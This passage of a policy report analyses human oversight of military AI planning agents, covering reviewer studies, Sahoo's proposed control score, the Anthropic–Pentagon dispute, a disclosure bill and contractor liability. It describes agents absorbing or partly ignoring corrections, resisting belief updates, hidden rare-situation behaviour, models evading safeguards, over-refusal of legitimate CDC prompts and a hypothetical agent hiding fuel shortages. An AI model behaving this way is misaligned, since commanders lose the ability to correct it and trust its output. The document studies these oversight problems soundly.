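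People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Can people review an agent's work?

Checking a plan takes more work than identifying an aircraft. The closest evidence comes from civilian experiments in which people reviewed many steps of an agent's work.

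In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers made the agent produce a faulty program that still passed the automatic checks. They had told participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants missed the fault in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

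A headquarters that adds rule-checking software could have the same problem. If the software confirms that a convoy has enough fuel, the officer may assume that someone has checked the rest of the plan.

Time spent on a task mattered more than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. If a staff officer also needed 10.8 minutes per proposal, reviewing 200 proposals a day would take 36 hours.

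Advanced programmers also fixed more of the hidden faults than beginners did, 57 per cent against 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests choosing approvers for their knowledge of logistics rather than their familiarity with the software.

An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

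Better displays may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that operates a web browser. With the existing display, which lists the agent's steps, ten of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices ended in a wrong answer. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display. Participants often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

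Software could instead direct reviewers to the important choices. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for monitors that look for important choices an agent made without telling the user, such as an assumption it adopted when its instructions were incomplete. An officer could check five assumptions more easily than 500 steps, but the monitor would have to pick the ones that matter.

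None of these experiments tested military staff working with a planning agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people supervise AI in real work. If officers caught hidden faults as often as the programmers did, about 39 per cent of the time, they would cut an agent's harmful proposals from ten in 1,000 to about six. That improvement is real, but far too small to replace evidence about the agent.

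### Why a high approval rate proves little

A headquarters may report that its officers approve 98 per cent of an agent's proposals. The agent could be very good, or the officers could have stopped reading. In this invented example, officers in both headquarters approve every good proposal:

| Per 1,000 proposals | Good agent, careful officers | Poor agent, inattentive officers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 20 | 180 |
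| Bad proposals that officers reject | 18 (90%) | 18 (10%) |
| Approval rate | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Bad proposals that officers approve | 2 | 162 |

Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. Both can happen at once. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A reliable agent may therefore make its supervisors worse at catching its rare mistakes.

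Richard and colleagues recommend recording every rejection and the reason for it. This helps, but both headquarters in the example would record 18 rejections. To tell the two headquarters apart, testers must plant known mistakes among the real proposals, as they would for reviewers of test runs, and count how many the officers catch. If an officer approved a planted proposal, separate software would have to withdraw it before it became an order. Testers should plant mistakes sparingly, because officers who expect one every hour will read more carefully than they normally do.

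### Sahoo's attempt to measure control

Planted mistakes test the officer, but a commander also needs to know whether the agent responds properly to correction. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), by a fellow at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, proposes measuring this continuously during an operation. The paper describes six ways people can lose control of military agents and gives a measure for each. The table's middle column applies them to the force-allocation agent.

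| Failure | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The commander says "keep the eastern route open" and wants guards, but the agent sends engineers | Interpretive alignment |
| Correction absorption | The agent acknowledges an order to release trucks but keeps using most of them | Correction impact |
| Belief resistance | The agent treats a depot as open after an officer says it has closed | Epistemic alignment |
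| Commitment irreversibility | Many small moves together use up the reserve | Irreversibility budget remaining |
| State divergence | The officer still has this morning's plan in mind | Time since the last confirmed update |
| Cascade severance | Agents treat one another's odd behaviour as hostile, and all become harder to correct | Share of agents that respond and behave consistently |

To measure interpretive alignment, testers give the agent *N* instructions with agreed meanings. They score the distance *d* between the intended meaning and the agent's interpretation from 0 to 1, and subtract the average distance from 1:

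interpretive alignment = 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *N*

Correction impact is the change in behaviour that a correction causes, divided by the change the operator intended. If an officer orders the agent to release 20 trucks and it releases eight, its correction impact is 0.4. Sahoo would require at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones before certification.

The irreversibility budget limits how much an agent can do that people can't undo. Each action has a score from 0, for reading a database, to 1, for actions such as authorising the release of a weapon. The agent must stop and ask for permission when the total score of its actions reaches the commander's limit. The share of the budget remaining is 1 − (total used / budget).

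Epistemic alignment depends on the largest gap between the agent's confidence in any important assessment and the operator's. After scaling all six measures from 0 to 1, Sahoo takes the lowest as the control score:

control score = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

Operations are normal above 0.8. From 0.6 to 0.8, commanders monitor the agents more closely. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, they need explicit permission for each action, and below 0.2, they switch to a preset safe state. Software outside the agent enforces these restrictions, so the agent can't get around them by arguing.

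### The drone scenario

Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing.

| Minute | Event | Lowest measure | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | Correction impact | 0.92 | Normal |
| 23 | An enemy feeds in false sensor data, and three drones conclude that a valuable target is nearby | Epistemic alignment | 0.64 | Closer monitoring |
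| 28 | The commander tells the drones to ignore the target, but one moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away | Epistemic alignment | 0.58 | Reversible actions only |
| 33 | The commander resets that drone's beliefs from the false source | Irreversibility budget remaining | 0.71 | Closer monitoring |
| 45 | The commander confirms the state of every drone | Not stated | 0.86 | Normal |

The score fell to 0.58 because epistemic alignment was that low, although Sahoo attributes the drop to the drone's partial response to the correction. Correction impact was higher, at 0.67, so the score would still have been 0.58 if the drone had obeyed completely and its beliefs had stayed the same.

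Sahoo also scales correction impact inconsistently. At minute 28 he divides the drone's 0.4 by a target of 0.6, which gives 0.67, but at minutes 0 and 33 he uses a target of 1. With a target of 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 would have been 0.40, at the edge of the next level of restriction.

The recovery at the end has a bigger problem, because the drones can't regain any irreversibility budget they have used. With 71 per cent left at minute 33, the score can't later rise to 0.86. For the mission to return to normal, the commander would have had to more than double the budget or reset the count, and the scenario mentions neither.

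### How far can a commander trust the score?

Sahoo's main proposal is to keep measuring human control during an operation instead of asking once whether a human is in the loop. This makes sense because control can weaken as the operation proceeds. He also suggests sending agents small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders. These could reveal that an agent has become less responsive before it ignores an important correction.

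Nobody has tested the score on a real system, and no evidence supports its thresholds. Sahoo accepts that the measures need calibration and that defining distance between meanings is an unsolved problem. Two experienced officers could disagree about what "support the main effort" means, so a measure of how badly an agent misunderstood it would be mostly a matter of opinion. Averaging can also hide a disastrous error, because an agent that understands 99 instructions perfectly and completely reverses the hundredth still scores 0.99.

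The intended effect of a correction is just as hard to measure, unless the order contains a number. Sahoo's formula compares the size of the changes but doesn't specify their direction. An agent that should send 20 trucks east but sends 20 west could therefore get a perfect score.

Epistemic alignment can also reward a careless officer. If the officer copies the agent's confidence in every assessment, the gap is zero and the measure is perfect. An officer who confirms each update without reading it also keeps the score for recent updates high. The control score therefore can't reveal whether an officer is approving everything without review, and neither can a high approval rate. An officer who disagrees with the agent after careful thought lowers the control score.

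Sahoo warns that an enemy could use false data to lower the score and force working agents into restricted modes. He proposes varying the thresholds unpredictably to make this harder. This would also make it harder for a commander to know when the agents will stop.

### What a buyer could still put in a contract

A buyer can use the more measurable parts of the framework without adopting the score. For the force-allocation agent, the contract could require that:

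- separate software counts irreversible actions from a list the buyer has approved, and blocks further ones when the agent reaches its limit
- the agent carries out corrections with a measurable result, such as "release 20 trucks within ten minutes", in 300 varied tests without a failure, enough under the 3/*n* rule to support a success rate of at least 99 per cent
- every figure in a proposal links to its source, and an officer can withdraw a false source along with everything the agent derived from it
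- the system records each decision, the time the officer spent on it and the reason for any rejection, and lets testers plant mistakes safely
- the agent loses permission to send orders if an officer misses a scheduled update

The buyer should also make acceptance depend on a test in which officers from the headquarters that will use the software review its proposals at wartime speed. If they catch 90 per cent of planted mistakes at six proposals an hour but only 40 per cent at 20, the contract can require the software to show them no more than six an hour and queue the rest.

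The contractor can build the queue of plans awaiting approval but can't supply the officers to review them. When the queue grows during a crisis, the commander will have to add reviewers, accept slower decisions or let officers approve plans they haven't read. The commander should choose between these options before the agent enters service. If the choice is to let officers approve unread plans, an authorised official should formally accept the risk.

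## What may a developer refuse, and what must it tell the military?

The frontier developer that trained the model inside a military agent can refuse to sell it, or ask for contractual limits on how the military uses it. But once the model runs on a classified network, the developer may be unable to check whether users keep to those limits. What the developer must tell the military about the model depends mostly on what the buyer asked for.

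### Who knows what

The developer trains the model, a contractor builds the agent around it, and the military connects the agent to its own data and runs it. Each has information the others need.

| | Knows | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | How it trained the model, and where the model failed in its own tests | Classified prompts, plans and results |
| Contractor | The agent's tools, memory and control loop | The model's training, and much of what happens on the military's network |
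| Military user | The mission, the data, the orders and what happened next | How the developer trained the model, and why it behaves as it does |

Suppose the headquarters notices that the force-allocation agent never includes one repair depot in its proposals. The contractor could find that the depot comes last in a very long query result. The developer may already know from its own tests that the model tends to miss items near the end of long inputs. Together these facts would explain the failure, but security rules may stop the headquarters from sending its logs to either company.

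A lawsuit between the developer Anthropic and the Pentagon has produced an unusually detailed account of how little a developer can see of the military's use of its model. The account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. After Anthropic supplies the model, it can't access it, alter it or shut it down, and it can't read the Pentagon's prompts. A safeguard gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the safeguard can't block anything.

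The department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the department approves it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work, then compare its behaviour with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic responds to questions and feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests. Much of this account comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector business, who has an obvious interest in the case, but the department offered no evidence against it. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers might see much more.

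### The contracts of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to help develop agentic workflows for national security missions, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The department didn't specify the missions.

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The companies are SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

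The wording resembles a rule in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, which told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the developer adds no limits on the military's use of a model beyond those in law. Many of the companies have nonetheless said the military won't use their tools for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Greek newspaper To Vima published in May. The Pentagon replied that it doesn't intend to do either and companies should trust it to use AI responsibly. A company's public statement probably gives it little right to object later unless the contract contains the same promise.

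The May agreements' terms on safeguards, updates and developers' staff are much less well documented than Anthropic's. The court order mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department, but only because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly dismissed it as "safety theater" in a message to his employees. He was a rival writing hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with his company, so his description is weak evidence of what the layer does.

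NVIDIA and Reflection develop open models, which customers can copy and run on their own computers. This could help a certifier, because testers can examine the model's internals and the supplier can't withdraw the approved version.

### How the Anthropic dispute unfolded

Anthropic had already loosened its usual terms for the military. By January 2026 the military terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while both prohibitions were in force.

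The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

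Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, objected to needing a company's permission. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to either limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned, in a conversation with a software vendor, the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

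On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the department might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

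Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

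### Two courts, two answers

A supply-chain risk designation lets the department keep a company's products out of sensitive systems. The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department by two votes to one |
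| Main reason | The law covers covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic stated its terms openly | The law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motive |
| Latest state | In effect when the Washington court ruled | Anthropic's request for a rehearing was pending on 20 November |

Lin had blocked the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. The department conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Lin also noted that the department remains free to choose another AI vendor.

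The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the department. In April it refused to suspend the second designation because it didn't want to manage how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing national security work that the department considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as reported in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the designation doesn't require a bad motive.

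The disagreement is partly about the verb "manipulate". The law in the California case refers to an adversary who may "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a system. The law in the Washington case includes the words "otherwise manipulate", which the majority took to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a developer could become a supply-chain risk by openly training restrictions into its model. Anthropic says the law would then presumptively cover every government contractor. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

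For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it on department work. The Washington ruling doesn't stop other federal agencies from using Claude. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

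### Can a developer interfere with a model it can't reach?

Both courts had to consider whether Anthropic could undermine a military system. Michael's memorandum to Hegseth warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The evidence in the California case contradicts this for a model already in use, and the department has since backed away from the claim.

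But a developer can still train restrictions into a model before delivering it, and the model will follow them even on a network with no outside connection. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to solve the problem. A planning agent built on that model could have refused similar prompts at a headquarters preparing to defend against a biological attack.

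Tests before deployment should catch blunt refusals like these, but they are much less likely to catch a model that behaves normally except in some rare situation, whether or not its developer intended this. The department is right to be concerned about that, but this is a weak reason to single out Anthropic. The department conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it offered no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with a model. If the department is worried about hidden behaviour, it should test models from Google and OpenAI just as rigorously.

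In his memorandum, Michael also warned that Claude could "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. A deployed Claude model is fixed, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it instead of updating it like ordinary software. This helps a certifier, because the model in use is the one that testers examined. The agent around it can still drift as its memory fills with notes, but those notes come from the headquarters' own use.

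### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

The department's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and a court martial can punish an officer who breaks it, whereas a software company's managers answer to its owners. Missile makers, by comparison, do not approve targets. If eight suppliers each set their own rules, a commander would have to remember what each model was allowed to do, perhaps in the middle of an attack. An officer facing a swarm of drones has no time to ask a company for an exception.

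Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's position, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

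Anthropic says it never sought to approve operations. Amodei has said that the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A company that knows where its product fails can refuse to sell it for those uses without taking control of the customer's operations, and a clause saying that a use is lawful doesn't make the product any more reliable. Anthropic also stated its limits openly, had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's network, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

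The surveillance limit has a separate justification. Laws written when people had to read records one at a time may permit much broader surveillance when AI can read all of them. A company can reasonably decline to take part until legislators have considered the change.

The department is right not to want to depend on exceptions granted by telephone, but it could solve that problem by buying a different model, and by May it had eight other suppliers. A refusal would matter more if only one developer's model could do the job, or if replacing it took a long time. For months, Claude was one of the few models available on classified networks, through Palantir's Maven platform, and To Vima reports that the military used it in the war with Iran. Buyers should therefore settle a developer's limits before they build its model into a system that a headquarters relies on.

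An executive order of June 2026 could make it harder for developers to maintain broad bans on military use, although it doesn't override private contract terms, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

### Permitted use and technical fitness

A commander can learn what the contract permits from an "any lawful use" clause, but not whether the model can do the job. For example, planning the movement of supply units is lawful, and neither of Anthropic's two restrictions would have prevented it, but Claude could still do it badly.

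Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons mostly because it doesn't consider current models reliable enough to control them, so better models and better test results could resolve that objection. Its objection to mass surveillance is mostly about values and would remain even if Claude worked perfectly, since a more capable model would make the surveillance more intrusive. The negotiators treated both objections as restrictions on use, so a technical disagreement about what Claude could do reliably became part of an argument about who commands the military. The court cases didn't settle the technical disagreement because they were about how the government had treated Anthropic.

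It would be better to handle objections on principle separately from concerns about reliability. If a developer objects to a use on principle, it can decline to sell for that use, and test data won't change its mind. If it says its model is too unreliable, the department can ask for the evidence and, if it disagrees, have an authorised official sign to accept the risk. The developer couldn't veto that decision, but the official would make it knowing what the developer knew.

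For the force-allocation agent, a developer could supply a statement of fitness that covers:

- the kinds and lengths of planning task it has tested, with error rates
- known failures, such as inventing figures when a database is offline
- signs that the model recognises tests or behaves differently in them
- what has changed since the last version
- the military uses it hasn't tested at all

None of this would require the developer to see a classified plan. The contractor would still have to test the complete agent, and the headquarters would have to test it with its own staff and data. Some of the information would be commercially sensitive, and a developer competing with eight others has little reason to volunteer its failures. The buyer would therefore have to make the statement a condition of the contract, or Congress would have to require it.

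### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

On 29 September 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require some disclosure. The bill drew wider attention when DefenseScoop reported on it on 8 October.

Senate bill S. 5601 covers companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. A company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill could therefore cover both the developer of a model and a large contractor that builds agents on it. It would not cover a small firm with only a $20 million contract for a headquarters agent.

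The defense secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue the detailed rules. Vincent and The Vanguard USA describe these main duties:

| When | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| With a bid | Report its security measures, including staff vetting, access controls and protection against theft of the model |
| At least every 90 days | Certify that its information is still accurate and complete |
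| Within 72 hours | Report an incident that presents an acute national security risk, such as the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) |
| Within seven days of finding that a problem is material | Report a vulnerability in the model or worrying behaviour |

Companies would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. This would help a certifier, because a model that has evaded a safeguard in a coding task may also try to evade a limit on troop movements.

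However, the 90-day certificate covers only the accuracy of the company's information. A company could truthfully report that its model often evades safeguards and still comply fully. The department would then have to decide whether to keep using the model. Ninety days is also a long interval for a department that wants new models within 30 days of release, because it could adopt three models between certificates. The seven-day rule would help with serious problems, but the seven days start only when someone finds that the problem is material, so a company that is slow to reach that conclusion has longer to report it.

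The sponsors have somewhat different aims. Banks told DefenseScoop he wants to stop insider threats and protect America's lead in AI. Gillibrand said the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The bill's title and most of its reporting duties fit Banks's concern better. The bill would cover planning errors only if they counted as vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour.

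The Senate Armed Services Committee received the bill in September, and there was no public sign of further action by early December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Congress was still working on the defence authorisation act for 2027 on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Sponsors of smaller defence bills often try to add them to that act. Democrats will control both houses from January, which should help Gillibrand if the bill has to start again.

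Even if it passes, a developer can report only what it knows. The duties described above require companies to inform the Pentagon, but not the reverse. If the force-allocation agent, running on a classified network, started hiding fuel shortages, the headquarters would see it first. Unless someone there was authorised to tell the developer, it could go on certifying its information in good faith while supplying the same model to other headquarters.

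## Who answers for harm done by an approved agent?

Suppose the force-allocation agent relies on an old note that a bridge can carry 70 tonnes, and proposes sending a supply convoy across it. A staff officer approves the move without checking the note. The bridge collapses, killing two American soldiers and a local farmer. "Who answers for this?" could mean four different things:

| Kind of answerability | Who answers | What matters | Possible consequence |
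|---|---|---|---|
| Liability in court | The contractor | Whether the agent was defective, and whether the government chose the feature that caused the harm | Damages for the families |
| Duties under the contract | The contractor | Whether the company delivered what it promised | Repairs, lost payments or termination |
| Individual responsibility | Commanders and officials | What they knew or should have known | Discipline or prosecution |
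| State responsibility | The United States | Whether its forces broke international law | Compensation |

All four could apply to the same accident, but quite possibly none of them would.

### The government contractor defence

The soldiers' families would probably start with the contractor, because they can't sue the government. Under the Feres doctrine, named after a 1950 Supreme Court case, the government isn't liable for injuries service members suffer in the course of their service. *When You Are Injured on Active Duty* (Wright, 2026) explains that they may still be able to sue a federal contractor. The families would first have to show under state law that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the deaths. This is harder when an officer approved the move.

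The contractor could then use a defence that comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but couldn't get out and drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed, because it opened outward and water pressure held it shut. The Court held that a supplier of military equipment isn't liable under state law for a design defect if:

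1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications
2. the equipment conformed to them
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not

The Court reasoned that choosing a military design often means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that Congress doesn't let people sue the government over such choices. If people could sue the manufacturer instead, the manufacturer would raise its prices and the government would pay anyway. The first two conditions limit the defence to features that a government officer actually considered. Without the third condition, a supplier would have a reason to keep quiet about risks that might lose it the contract.

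The Court also gave two examples that matter for AI. If an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no real interest in which way the hatch opens, so the manufacturer gets no protection. If the government buys an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer must generally still obey state safety law in building it.

### Does a planning agent have a precise specification?

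A contract for a force-allocation agent could easily resemble the one for the air conditioner. It might require proposals within ten minutes that respect fuel limits in 99 per cent of cases, and let the contractor decide how the agent produces them. The military wants such an agent because nobody has to write its plans in advance. No official decided that the agent should rely on an old note about a bridge, so a court has no government choice to protect. A commercial model that the department adopts within 30 days of its public release looks even more like the stock helicopter.

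The contractor's best reply would draw on a 2019 appeals court ruling about the crash of an Osprey aircraft, reproduced in FindLaw's *Determan v. The Boeing Company*. The parents of a man who died in the crash argued that the government had approved only performance standards for the system that filters the air entering the engines. They lost, because the government had approved a detailed specification and a final drawing that both incorporated the filter's design. The court added that a contractor doesn't need the government's consent for every possible defect. (The ruling is an unpublished memorandum, so it doesn't bind later courts.)

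An AI contractor could make the same argument if officials had reviewed the agent's memory, tools and checking software in detail. The contractor could say the officials knowingly chose an agent that keeps notes over one that forgets them, and accepted the risk of outdated notes in return for continuity. That argument would be much more convincing if the records showed that someone had discussed how long notes should last.

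The defence will probably work better for some parts of an agent than for others. The contractor has a strong case if the government approved the exact rule that the checking software applies, and the rule was wrong. The case is weak if the model misread a bridge report, because an official can approve an exact model file but can't tell from it how the model will read a particular report. *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, an online legal analysis, predicts significant litigation over how the defence applies to AI.

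Conformity is also easier to prove for a hatch than for an agent, because an inspector can compare a hatch with a drawing. In the Osprey case, the government's own certification was enough, and the court relied on an earlier ruling that such certification counts when it follows careful scrutiny. A certificate for an agent could therefore protect its contractor in court. But the certificate covers the agent as tested, and by the time the bridge collapses the agent may have weeks of new notes. The families would say that the government never certified this agent. The contractor would reply that it delivered the note-keeping agent the specification required. If the specification also allows a failure rate, such as one seriously harmful proposal in 100, an agent could kill people and still conform.

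### What would a warning have to contain?

A useful warning from the contractor would describe the failure, the conditions that produce it and how often it happened in tests. It might report, for example, that the agent relied on an outdated bridge rating in 12 of 400 runs, always when its memory was more than 30 days old. A general notice that AI makes mistakes would probably achieve little, since the government already knows that.

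The condition covers only dangers that the supplier knew about, not those it should have found. The Court rejected a stricter rule that would also have required a contractor with a real part in the design to tell the government about alternatives. Covering only known dangers gives a supplier some reason not to look for problems, because a company that never tests old memories has nothing to report about them. The department can reduce this incentive by requiring those tests in the contract.

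The model's developer may know about a weakness that the contractor doesn't. A court would presumably consider each company's knowledge separately, so the contractor could keep its defence even though the developer knew about the danger.

### Does it matter that the harm happened in a war?

Several federal appeals courts used to protect contractors much more broadly when a claim arose from combat, but the U.S. Supreme Court ended that broader protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016, an employee of one of Fluor's subcontractors who was secretly working for the Taliban blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army blamed Fluor for failing to supervise the man. Lower courts had dismissed Hencely's suit because it was connected with combat.

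On 22 April the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the suit could continue. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the government had required Fluor to hire Afghans but had not told it to leave this worker unsupervised. Even if the law protects combat decisions, it would protect a contractor only when the contractor's act can reasonably count as "the military's own conduct or decision". The Court did not decide whether Fluor had been negligent.

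In the bridge accident, much would depend on why the old note was still there. If the contractor's engineers were supposed to delete expired notes every week and forgot, the contractor would be in much the same position as Fluor. If the headquarters had ordered them to keep every note, the contractor could say it was following instructions.

The staff officer's approval complicates both cases. The contractor would argue that sending the convoy became the military's own decision once the officer approved it. The families could answer that the officer chose to send a convoy but not to rely on a false figure. It is unclear which argument would win. An approval that catches few mistakes could still protect the contractor from liability.

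Justice Samuel Alito objected in his dissent that such suits make courts judge military decisions and could expose sensitive documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). This objection is stronger for a suit over a planning agent than for one against a company that runs a vehicle yard, because the best evidence would be the agent's trajectories, which would be full of classified reports. The government can ask a court to exclude state secrets, so a family with a good claim might be unable to prove it.

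The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could restore wider protection, as it did for contractors in atomic weapons tests, or limit protection to companies following specific orders. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were expected to reconsider their risks and prices.

After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and the companies that built the ship's computerized Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims because they arose from combat. After *Hencely*, similar claims would probably still fail against a company whose system worked as the military had ordered, but they might do better if the system had departed from its specification.

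### What the contractor owes the department

Even if no one was hurt, the department can enforce its contract by rejecting the agent, demanding repairs, withholding payment or ending the agreement, depending on the terms. If a company knowingly lies about its product to get paid, the False Claims Act can make it pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A company that described its agent honestly isn't liable under the Act just because the agent produces a bad plan. Prototype agreements such as those the Defense Innovation Unit uses don't automatically include the standard procurement clauses, so the negotiators decide most of the remedies.

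Since *Hencely*, these terms also matter more to injured people. Suppose the contract requires the contractor to suspend the agent whenever an alarm shows that its behaviour has drifted beyond a set limit. A contractor that ignores the alarm has broken its instructions and will find it hard to claim the military's protection. If the contractor reports the alarm and the headquarters orders it to keep the agent running, the decision is the military's and the contractor is protected.

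### Commanders and foreseeability

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of war crimes that subordinates commit if the commander knew or had reason to know about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits an agent badly because software can't commit a crime. It would still apply if a staff officer deliberately used the agent to plan unlawful attacks and the commander knew and did nothing.

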